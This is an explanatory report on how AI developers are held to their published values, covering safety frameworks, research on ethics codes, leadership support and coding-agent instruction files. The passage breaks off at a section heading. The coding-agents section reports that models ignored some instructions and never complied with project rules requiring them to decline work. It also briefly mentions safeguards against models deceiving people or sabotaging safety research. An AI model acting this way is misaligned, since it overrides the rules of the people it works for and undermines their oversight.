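# How AI companies are held to their own stated values, and which methods work

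## What are stated values, and why do companies depart from them?

An artificial intelligence (AI) company's stated values are whatever it publicly says will guide its AI work, including ethical principles, safety policies and promises to governments. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reported that at least 84 initiatives had issued AI principles. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have since published longer documents about catastrophic risk, and California now requires the largest of them to publish one.

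A company's stated values have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Several structures are meant to ensure that someone does: support from senior managers, oversight by boards and internal auditors, ethics and safety teams, protection for staff who object, and audits by outsiders. Tracing what happens to a single promise inside a company helps show what these structures have to prevent.

### One promise and four ways to lose it

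In December 2023 OpenAI (2023), the developer of ChatGPT, published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, which described how it would test models for catastrophic risks. The framework covered four risks, including persuasion. OpenAI committed to scoring its models on each risk from "low" to "critical" and to releasing a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. For persuasion, a medium score meant that the model's writing was about as convincing as a typical human op-ed, and a high score meant that the model had the persuasive effect of "a country-wide change agent".

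Applying that sentence to a release takes a lot of work. Someone has to turn the definitions into a test with a cut-off. OpenAI's Preparedness team then has to run the test on the plain model and on copies trained further for misuse with no safeguards, and repeat it whenever the effective computing power behind the model more than doubles. The team reports to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company, which advises the leadership. For an engineer, the promise has become a task in a queue: building the evaluation, comparing the model's writing with people's, and holding the launch until the result is in.

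The first problem can be the wording of a stated value, which people may interpret differently. Two competent engineers could read "country-wide change agent" in OpenAI's framework and build tests that give the same model different scores. A similar dispute arose over another part of the framework in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated high-risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were designed to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that OpenAI took the safeguards to apply only if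 the model could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI set out that interpretation in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

Unlike the persuasion test, many promises have no one responsible for them, or have several people who each assume the job is someone else's. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, the people who set a product team's priorities and prepare its work for launch. Some, mostly at larger firms, assumed another team had dealt with responsible use. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. In earlier studies, engineers and ethicists had named product managers as the ones who decide, but these product managers named people above them.

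Deadlines lead companies to neglect their stated values even when the wording is clear and someone is responsible for them. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) spoke to staff whose job was to apply AI ethics to products, and found that work which might delay a launch risked being left undone. Companies rewarded measurable results, and it is hard to measure harm that has been prevented. Frequent reorganisations also separated the colleagues who knew what a team had agreed. A product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

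Finally, the company can change the promise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework. The company would now deal with the risk through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these is a score that blocks a release. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that the new version no longer required tests of models after further training, though Fortune (2025) noted that he was glad of the update overall. An engineer who stopped work on the persuasion test after the update would have broken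 no rule. A check on compliance alone can miss the largest departures, because a company can change its statement to match its practice, as OpenAI did here.

### Four kinds of statement

Principles are the most general kind of stated value. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, found 19 AI companies with their own statements, all of which mentioned bias, fairness or inclusion. Companies can easily agree on terms this general. "Transparency", for example, might oblige a company to explain an individual prediction, or only to describe in general terms how its system works.

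An internal policy sets out what employees should do, such as completing a review or recording a dataset's licence. Outsiders seldom see these policies, and only published ones count as stated values, but engineers have very little to follow if a principle never becomes a policy.

Safety frameworks are more specific. A developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds, and says which safeguards it will have in place when a model crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A framework can still leave much undecided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the revision, praised the clearer structure but objected that OpenAI had not said how certain it must be that a safeguard works. Because of this omission, it argued, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

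When a company makes a pledge to a government, the government can question the company about it later. These pledges can overlap with a company's own frameworks. OpenAI, for example, presented its 2023 framework as one way of meeting voluntary commitments it had made that July. Some commitments are now also legal requirements. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The companies must also follow their frameworks and may not mislead people about whether they do. Because of this law, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex became an allegation of lawbreaking.

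### Decoupling and ethics washing

Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice decoupling. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which tried to explain why organisations kept adding departments, programmes and rules even though researchers who watched them at work kept finding rules broken and decisions not carried out. Meyer and Rowan proposed that formal structures give an organisation legitimacy, which brings in money and helps it survive, whether or not the structures improve the work. Following the rules closely can get in the way of the work, because the rules are general and the work is particular, but dropping them would lose it support. The organisation therefore keeps the structure and lets daily work depart from it. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look too closely, data on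 results go uncollected, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Goals also stay vague, as when hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them.

Such an organisation holds together because its members share a "logic of confidence", the assumption that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. The product manager who trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool was relying on this assumption. Meyer and Rowan did not regard it as deceit, and thought it might even bring out people's best efforts.

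The charge of "ethics washing" is harsher because it concerns motive. De Laat traces the term to "greenwashing" and quotes a definition of it as the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour". The charge is that companies publish principles to improve their image and keep regulators away. De Laat searched the public record of 24 AI companies committed to such principles and concluded that the charge did not fit about three of the largest, which had built software tools for responsible AI and released them for free. About ten of the companies had publicly called for government regulation, mostly of high-risk uses. These findings are a fair answer to the claim that the commitments were all for show, but they are weaker evidence of what companies do in practice, since a web search can turn up a published tool but not whether product teams used it.

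A company's motives are harder to identify than the gap between its statements and its practice. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune thought stricter rules might also protect the company's lead over competitors.

That gap takes two forms, a distinction Ali and colleagues borrow from later organisational research. In the first, the company doesn't follow its policy, as when nobody runs the persuasion test. In the second, the team runs the test before every launch, but the practice doesn't serve its purpose because the score has little to do with whether the model manipulates people. An inspector with a checklist will catch only the first. Ali and colleagues expect the second to be common in AI ethics because results there are hard to measure.

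### What closes the gap

Recoupling is the process by which a stated policy comes to govern daily practice. Smith and colleagues summarise research on organisations, which finds that recoupling typically requires either outside pressure or commitment from top management. Outside pressure makes people answerable to others through regulation, audits or public scrutiny. Management's commitment has to show in budgets, targets, promotions and release decisions as well as in speeches. Either one should give employees incentives to follow the policy.

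This is in tension with Meyer and Rowan's older theory, in which outside pressure produces hollow structures in the first place and outside bodies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value. The two accounts are compatible if the effect of pressure depends on what outsiders ask for. A company can meet a demand for a framework just by writing one, but a demand to account for a particular release is harder to satisfy on paper. SB 53 contains both kinds of demand.

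Staff empowerment means giving employees the authority, resources and protection to act on the stated values or to object when the company breaks them. It is better understood as the way either of the two conditions affects the work than as a third condition. The product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* could protect private data or question a model's limits on their own initiative, but they needed backing from their superiors to audit a tool or delay a product. Ali and colleagues describe ethics workers who tried to make up for their lack of authority through persuasion and alliances, at considerable risk to themselves.

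Employees can occasionally resist a gap between their company's stated values and its practice, rather than just pass on its message. *Difficult Decoupling* (Turco, 2012) studied a company that sold support and services to new mothers, and used its employees' resistance to commercialisation to work out when such a gap, known as decoupling, becomes hard to achieve. One company of that kind is weak evidence for predictions about AI developers.

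### Why principles work better in medicine

Mittelstadt made the best-known case against relying on principles. He observed that AI principles had converged on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics, but argued that AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a formal duty of loyalty. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies' chief duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals forced it to revise its standards. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine has tested ways of putting principles into practice, including ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents, so clinicians rarely have to reason from a principle alone. Negligent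 doctors can lose the right to practise, whereas software engineers can keep working even if a professional association expels them.

Mittelstadt argued that without these supports, words such as "fairness" hide disagreement. They are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can hold incompatible versions of them sincerely and with good reason. The conflict becomes apparent only when developers have to build something, and they then settle it as they see fit, under commercial pressure.

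One argument for stated principles is that they help employees, who can cite a published company promise instead of relying on a personal objection. Smith and colleagues found that product managers used principles to justify raising concerns even though their targets didn't reward doing so. *Organizational Culture as Material for Resistance*, a 2026 conference paper based on interviews in technology and media, describes workers who used their industry's own norms to challenge managers whose ethics they doubted.

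The disagreement is easy to overstate, since Mittelstadt also co-wrote *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which concludes that principles help when leadership or resources support them and can make matters worse when nothing does. The 2019 argument is out of date in one respect, because SB 53 now supplies some of the missing legal accountability. That accountability applies to safety frameworks at the largest companies, but not to principles such as fairness.

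### How anyone can tell whether a structure works

Efforts to hold a company to its stated values can succeed at three levels. The company may change a procedure, for instance by adding a persuasion test to its launch checklist. It may change a product, for instance when engineers alter a model because of what the test found. Or it may change a decision, and delay or cancel a release it wanted to make. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked 26 people working on AI ethics about practices and products separately. Many had established new processes and tools, but a wide gap remained between those and the direction of the product.

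Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. Researchers randomly choose which people see, for example, a code of ethics, so any difference between the two groups' choices must come from the code or from luck. The method suits individuals making small decisions, as in the experiments on written codes, but researchers can't randomly assign boards of directors to frontier developers.

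Surveys cover more people and workplaces but rely on what respondents report. Smith and colleagues surveyed 303 people in product roles and found that those whose organisation had a policy on generative AI had 14.44 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 5 percent of people without a policy reported such testing, the odds ratio would imply that about 43 percent of people with one did, which is less than nine times the share. The survey also doesn't establish that the policy came first, since a company that cares about safety may adopt both. Most respondents worked outside the IT industry, so the survey provides limited evidence about AI developers.

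Interviews are better at showing how things happen, including who raised a concern, who overruled it, and what the consequences were. They can't show how often these things happen, and the people who agree to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or their company's lawyers.

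In a before-and-after comparison, researchers study the same company on either side of a change, for example by comparing OpenAI's releases from before and after April 2025. This can reveal shifts in products and decisions that surveys would miss. But models, competitors and laws were all changing over the same months, so researchers also need to compare the company with similar ones that did not make the change.

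Single cases are often the only evidence about a decision to release a model. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported from company documents that Elon Musk's xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and violated it soon afterwards by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. A case like this proves that a departure can happen and sometimes shows how, but it can't show how often departures happen. Model Republic describes "a consistent pattern" of commitments giving way to launches, but watchdogs collect examples of failure, and if a safety team quietly delays a launch by a month, the public may never find out.

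## Does writing values down change what developers do?

Outsiders can rarely watch a developer decide whether to collect more user data than a feature needs, or whether to report a colleague's mistake. Researchers have instead asked developers about such choices in questionnaires, set them programming tasks, and asked companies what they have given up to follow their principles. The two most directly relevant experiments date from 2018 and 2020, before AI systems wrote much of the world's code, and neither took place inside an AI company.

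### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics for software work in 1972 and calls it a basis for ethical decision-making. When the ACM revised the code in 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested that claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

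Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on Software Engineering Stack Exchange, and two resembled well-known scandals. In one, the developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work. This was similar to a dispute over self-driving car code that an engineer took home from Waymo before joining Uber. In the other, the developer had to decide whether to write software to evade a test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during inspections.

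The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among students or professionals. This was still true when the researchers left out students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the page describing the company. In the hard-drive scenario, 84 percent of the professionals in each group chose to stay late.

NC State, the researchers' university, announced the finding in a press release titled *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. That title goes further than the data allow, because the groups were small. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a single comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true gap is more than about 25 percentage points. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular option,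 compared with 50 percent of those who didn't, but the gap was not statistically significant after correction for 11 comparisons. The control group had also read that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured only what the ACM's text adds to such a general statement.

The answers were also hypothetical. McNamara and colleagues chose a questionnaire after pilot interviews in which people seemed uncomfortable discussing their own decisions, and it recorded what participants thought they would do. Participants faced no deadline or pressure from a manager. Under those pressures, a code might help less, if employees forget it, or more, if they can cite it to a manager. An employer can also dismiss staff for breaking its rules, which the ACM cannot do. The result fits Mittelstadt's argument that general principles don't settle particular decisions, but the experiment did not test a company rule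 that managers enforce.

Codes have a better record in other occupations. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present and two that found no effect. One of the two was a 1998 experiment with business students, on which they modeled their own.

A side finding may be more useful for designing ethics training. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had been willing to write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their choices resemble notorious cases might work where a code of ethics does not. But the researchers did not choose who knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

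### Reminders, guidance and better data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) judged what engineers built rather than their answers to hypothetical questions. About 400 machine-learning engineers took part, roughly 80 percent from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of details that appear on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people. This produced 8.2 million predictions that could be compared with real test scores. The researchers also included candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether a program treated them differently.

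The researchers randomly assigned the engineers different data and guidance. Some received training data that represented the whole population, and the rest received a skewed sample. The registered plan for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), called this sample a "dataset of convenience" with a bias against women. Some of the engineers with skewed data got nothing else, some also got a plain-language reminder that the data might be biased, and some got both the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples. Under the plan, accuracy on a representative population would determine students' grades and freelancers' bonuses.

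Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, and engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered. It did little to reduce bias, meaning errors that ran consistently in one direction. The technical paper helped the engineers who understood it to reduce bias. But most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and as a group they wrote worse programs than engineers who had only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their plan that programmers might misunderstand new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

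The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. According to the plan, students faced either a higher or a lower accuracy threshold for passing, and earned more or less extra credit for the same improvement. These incentives had more effect on engineers with representative data, who also spent more hours on the task. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort. They explain that an additional hour improves a program more when the data are good, so engineers have more reason to keep working. An engineer with a skewed sample may spend part of that hour fitting the program to the sample's errors.

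The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But engineers of the same gender tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

Of the interventions Cowgill and colleagues tested, the reminder was the closest to a written principle. It improved the engineers' programs but did little to reduce bias. Better data helped more, and collecting it costs money, so the effect of a fairness principle may depend more on the data budget than on how carefully engineers read the principle. These engineers also lost marks or money if their programs misjudged women, an incentive that many employees don't have.

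### What principles have cost start-ups

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports a survey on whether companies will give up money for their principles, which neither experiment could show. The survey received 225 responses from founders and senior managers of AI start-ups in early 2021. Of the 160 firms in the main analysis, 93 (58 percent) had a set of AI principles.

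The researchers asked firms with principles whether following them had led to a costly decision. Of these firms, 37 (40 percent) had turned down business, 33 (35 percent) had stopped using certain training data, and 10 (11 percent) had dismissed an employee. More than half reported at least one such decision. Dropping data can change a product, and turning away a customer changes what the company does, so the survey captures effects that an experiment on individual developers cannot.

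The executives were describing their own firms, though, and Bessen and colleagues warn that some might have made the same choices anyway. The survey put the question only to firms with principles, so it can't show how often other firms turn down business on ethical grounds. It also didn't record how much the refused work was worth. The response rate was about 6 percent, and firms proud of their conduct may have been more willing to reply.

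Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI principles, after adjustments for size and location. Start-ups that had reassigned staff or deleted data to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely to have them. Funding from investors had no clear effect.

The same relationships predicted whether start-ups made sacrifices. Those with a technology partner were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles and 15 points more likely to have dropped training data. Those with GDPR experience were 18 points more likely to have dropped data. Bessen and colleagues suggest that technology companies may prefer partners with principles, to limit their own liability, or may pass their norms on to them. Both explanations involve outside pressure, which fits research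 on recoupling. A third possibility is that conscientious founders both write principles and attract large partners.

### Knowing the principles and using them

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 practitioners in 43 countries in August and September 2024 about how they use ethics principles. Among those with experience developing AI, 68 percent said they considered AI ethics principles "always" or "often" in their work, and 12 percent said "rarely" or "never".

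People who knew more about the principles considered them more often, as did people who knew more about government initiatives such as the EU's AI Act. Years of experience made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for this knowledge. A person's role explained only about 3 percent of the variation in knowledge of the principles, but more than 15 percent of the variation in how often people considered them. People who know the principles equally well can therefore use them to different degrees because their jobs have different requirements. It is also hard to tell whether knowing the principles leads people to use them or using them leads people to know them, since someone whose job includes ethics reviews will learn the principles along the way.

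Baldwin and colleagues surveyed about 60 managers. Sixty percent said their company had put ethics guidelines in place for AI, and 52 percent said it regularly audited its systems for compliance. Asked who was responsible for making sure people followed the principles, 64 percent named the development team and 64 percent named upper management, as managers could give more than one answer.

Self-reports like these can hide a gap between what people write and what they do. One AI researcher wrote "Honestly I lie" about the ethics statements that accompany research papers, and admitted to repeating the same two sentences denying any risk. Anyone counting statements would have recorded that researcher as complying.

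Commercial priorities widen the gap between knowing ethical values and acting on them. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Respondents who prioritized high quality standards reported significantly less interference. The groups were small, but the answers match what Ali and colleagues heard from ethics workers about launches.

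### Instructions for coding agents

Developers now also write rules for coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and make changes to a program with little supervision. The rules go in configuration files, most of which contain instructions in ordinary language. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used two language models, checked against human readers, to search for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and found them in 39.4 percent of the files and 61.5 percent of the projects. They counted generously, treating an instruction to keep passwords out of the code as privacy protection whether or not the developer had ethics in mind.

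Most of the rules concern the people running the project. For example, they require the agent to get a human's approval before an irreversible step, or to admit what it hasn't tested. Only 5.6 percent of files dealt with fairness. Gao and colleagues read 93 of those closely and found instructions about translation, disabled users and people with less expertise, but none about bias or discrimination, which the Australian principle covers by definition. The omission shows how much of a principle can be lost when somebody turns it into instructions, though it breaks no promise, because public GitHub projects are not bound by companies' principles.

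Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the files, but Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) did in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* They used scripts to check whether changes that agents had made in real projects followed instructions of all kinds. The agents followed instructions more often than not, but the instructions split into some that they followed consistently and others that they essentially never followed.

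Wording accounts for part of the difference. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the files for 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to place a marker comment in every function it added or changed. They tested four phrasings of the rule on each of four models. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent followed the rule throughout.

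| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add or modify…" | "Never add or modify… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Claude Sonnet 5 and made no difference to Claude Opus 5, so a company that changes models can't assume that its written rules will keep working. The two non-Claude models ran in a different coding tool, which may have partly contributed to their low scores.

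Rules that require an agent to stop work are a harder test of compliance than rules that require it to add a comment, which takes almost no effort. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a July 2026 evaluation by Yang, He and Zhou, which tested whether four models followed open-source projects' rules for AI contributions. Where the rules required the agent to decline the work, no model ever complied, even when the prompt included the exact text of the rule. Developers can enforce some rules without relying on the agent to comply, for example with a setting that blocks it from reading a file of passwords. Such settings and scripts made up only 1.4 percent of the files in which Gao and colleagues found ethics-related content, although their method may have missed constraints written purely as code.

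## How much does support from leaders matter?

Following a principle can mean collecting better data, paying for extra tests or releasing a product late. Engineers can propose all of these, but they seldom control the budget or the launch date. Researchers therefore often point to senior managers when explaining why some companies follow their stated values more closely than others.

### What leaders have to provide

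The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, describes leadership commitment in unusual detail. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. An executive who runs research or product development should own the risks from that work, so that the person responsible for the risks can change the product. A second executive, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor how the company manages the risks. This person may not also run research or products, and so has no personal stake in launching a product. The code also assigns duties to the board.

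Companies that sign the code must also give the people responsible for these risks staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risk, but the code sets no amounts. Its provisions on culture are even looser. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code lists possible signs of one, such as leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys finding that employees feel comfortable raising concerns. The survey is the most useful of these because it checks whether the leaders' message reached staff.

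The code can also require a company to delay a release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier case for the model's safety, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. But to make a release easier, a company acting in good faith may send its full report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version on time.

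Employees' accounts suggest that leaders at many companies give responsible AI work little support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Managers tended to direct new hires towards products and models, and staff who tested for bias or privacy problems had to fit their work into product teams' schedules. Employees often met resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so the count shows that the complaint is common but doesn't measure how much companies spend.

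Estimates of safety spending at frontier developers are rough. In a newspaper opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Any such figure depends on which jobs count as safety work, since an engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests may work on a product team.

A company's promise to pause is hard to judge until keeping it would hurt the company, which can withdraw the promise before then. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, urged Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its safety framework. The index also praised the framework as comparatively detailed and noted its commitments to outside audits, so a company can strengthen its procedures while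 weakening its promise to pause.

### What product managers reported

The study of product managers by Smith and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure the influence of leaders. Google funded it. A large Californian technology company sent the interview invitation to its staff and partners, on the understanding that the company would not see the data. All 25 interviewees worked in the United States, 80 percent of them in the technology industry.

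Several people described leaders as giving permission. One said that a clear expectation from the top "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about". Another wanted managers to tell employees "this is how you'll be measured", because their targets were otherwise all about growth and speed. A third described a tool in which product managers recorded each dataset's source and licence terms. Once someone approved the data, a reference number went into the product's record, where security or compliance staff could check it later. Knowing this gave people a reason to fill in the form even if they weren't paid more for it.

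Survey respondents reported which of four conditions existed in their organisation: principles, a policy on generative AI, clear incentives to use it responsibly, and leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI. They also reported which practices, from a list of responsible ones, they followed when using generative AI. For eight of these practices, Smith and colleagues calculated how strongly each condition was associated with following the practice, adjusting for the firm's size and industry.

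The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds compare the number of teams that do something with the number that don't. Suppose 10 percent of teams without a given condition carry out a practice. Their odds are 1 to 9. With an odds ratio of 4.42, teams that have the condition have odds of 4.42 to 9, so about 33 percent of them carry out the practice. The table applies the same calculation to the lowest and highest odds ratios for three of the conditions.

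| Condition | Odds ratios across the eight practices | Illustration: share acting with the condition, if 10% act without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have expressed commitment | 1.94 to 4.42 | 18% to 33% |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 to 7.06 | 17% to 44% |
| Generative AI policy | 2.20 to 14.44 | 20% to 62% |

All of these associations were statistically significant, but the study's abstract overstates them when it says leadership commitment and principles make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". In the illustration, an odds ratio of 14.44 makes the practice about six times as likely. That ratio is also for the link between generative AI policies and adversarial testing; the highest for leadership was 4.42. The 14.44 estimate is also imprecise, because only 14.2 percent of respondents, or about 43 people, reported any adversarial testing.

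Respondents ticked a box if their leaders had "expressed commitment", which a leader could do just by giving a speech. The survey had no question about whether those leaders had provided a budget or accepted a late launch. The odds ratios for leadership therefore apply to workplaces where employees had heard leaders express commitment, and presumably some of those leaders had also funded it.

### Cheap actions and costly ones

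Smith and colleagues divided the eight practices by what they require of a company. Three take little enough effort for one person to do: protecting private data, asking about a model's limits, and documenting data or models so that others can understand them. The other five require money, specialist skills or agreement between teams: audits, bias testing, adversarial testing, methods for explaining a model's output, and training in responsible AI.

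Clear incentives had a statistically significant association with all five high-effort practices but with only one of the low-effort ones, asking about a model's limits. This fits the interviews, in which product managers said they needed backing for the steps that took more effort. But the survey's evidence for such a divide is weaker than it looks. The odds ratio was 1.55 for data protection and documentation, the two practices without a significant link. That would still raise the share in the 10 percent illustration to about 15 percent. One of the significant odds ratios for incentives was only 1.87, and a survey of 303 people is too small to reliably distinguish that from 1.55. Incentives may also help with low-effort practices, but by too little for this survey to detect.

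The division also doesn't match how common the practices are. Training counts as costly because the employer usually has to provide it, yet 42.6 percent of respondents had taken some, more than had asked about a model's limits (38.3 percent). A company can buy an online course for everyone without delaying any product. Audits (25.4 percent) and adversarial testing were the least common practices, and are also the most likely to reveal a reason to delay a product.

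Smith and colleagues give delaying a product as an example of a costly action that needs incentives, but it was not among the eight practices in the survey, which are all procedures. The survey therefore can't show whether committed leaders are more likely to change a product because of a test result or to postpone its release.

### Whether leaders cause the difference

Each respondent described both the leaders and the practices, at a single point in time. Someone interested in responsible AI is more likely to remember the chief executive's speech about it and to ask about a model's limits. That alone could produce an association between leaders' support and better practices, even if the speech had no effect.

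Careful companies may also have both committed leaders and good practices. Adjusting for size and industry removes only part of this problem, since two banks of the same size can differ greatly in caution. Smith and colleagues suspect that companies introduce some measures together, such as publishing principles and launching a training course as parts of one strategy. If so, the odds ratio for principles partly reflects a decision by leaders, and it makes little sense to ask whether the principles or the decision produced the effect.

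The sample is another difficulty. Nearly a quarter of respondents worked in product marketing, and many people who qualified for the survey would have been using a chatbot for office work rather than building AI. An "audit" of a purchased tool is a much smaller job than an audit of a new model.

Other research does little to settle how much leaders' support matters. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two used controlled experiments. A large company could run one fairly easily by adding responsible AI goals to managers' targets in some product teams six months before the rest, then comparing what the teams tested, changed and postponed.

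Still, it is reasonable to think that leaders' support makes costly practices more likely, because someone has to approve the spending. The interviews and the survey agree on this, as do the many studies in which employees describe what happens without that support. The size of the effect is unknown, and the survey's odds ratios probably exaggerate it.

### Shared decisions in German start-ups

Leaders can also show commitment by giving employees a say. *German AI Start-Ups and “AI Ethics”* (Sloane and Zakrzewski, 2022) draws on 64 interviews, about two-thirds of them with founders. At one company that made computer vision software for factories, employees wanted to be able to refuse certain clients, particularly in the arms industry. The founders set up an ethics council made up of an employee, a doctoral candidate who was not on the payroll, and a student. The council surveyed the staff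 about what mattered to them and turned the answers into a spreadsheet called the "ethics matrix".

Employees then scored each potential client or project for ethical concern, and the company compared the average with fixed thresholds. Work with a low score could go ahead. The council discussed cases just above the threshold, and senior management rejected extreme cases outright. The procedure therefore applied to the choice of customers, a business decision that few ethics procedures cover. However, Sloane and Zakrzewski write that the founders "still effectively made each decision", so staff could influence decisions but not veto them.

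The founders had a business reason for sharing the decision. One explained that the company relied on young people who would work for lower salaries, and had to offer them a pleasant workplace and real participation in return. This gives the founders a reason to keep the scheme, because staff who joined for a say in choosing clients may leave if they lose it. It would be harder to make the same bargain with highly paid employees who have few comparable offers elsewhere.

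Other start-ups expected individuals to raise concerns in regular meetings or let them form working groups. Some groups met over lunch or in the company kitchen after work. One start-up let employees use company hours to write an ethics strategy, which they presented to everyone, including senior management. Paying for those hours is a small but real sign of commitment, and it spares employees from doing the company's ethics work in their free time.

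Sloane and Zakrzewski trace these habits to *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination, the German tradition of giving workers a voice in running companies. A 1920 law established works councils, which employees elect to represent them, and a 1976 law gave workers seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Few AI start-ups have unions, but founders and staff had grown up with the idea that employees should be heard. Copying the spreadsheet would not give an American company that expectation.

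Sloane and Zakrzewski's German study shows that a small company can give its staff a regular part in choosing clients, but it doesn't show how many contracts the company lost as a result. Smith and colleagues cite the study as a case in which leaders' commitment became part of how companies were run, and say that ethical practices succeeded there because people treated them as a shared responsibility. The evidence is too weak to support that explanation, because Sloane and Zakrzewski did not compare companies that shared decisions with companies that didn't, and the pandemic prevented them from watching any of the meetings. They also warn that start-ups already interested in ethics were more likely to take part.

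### Pay and promotion
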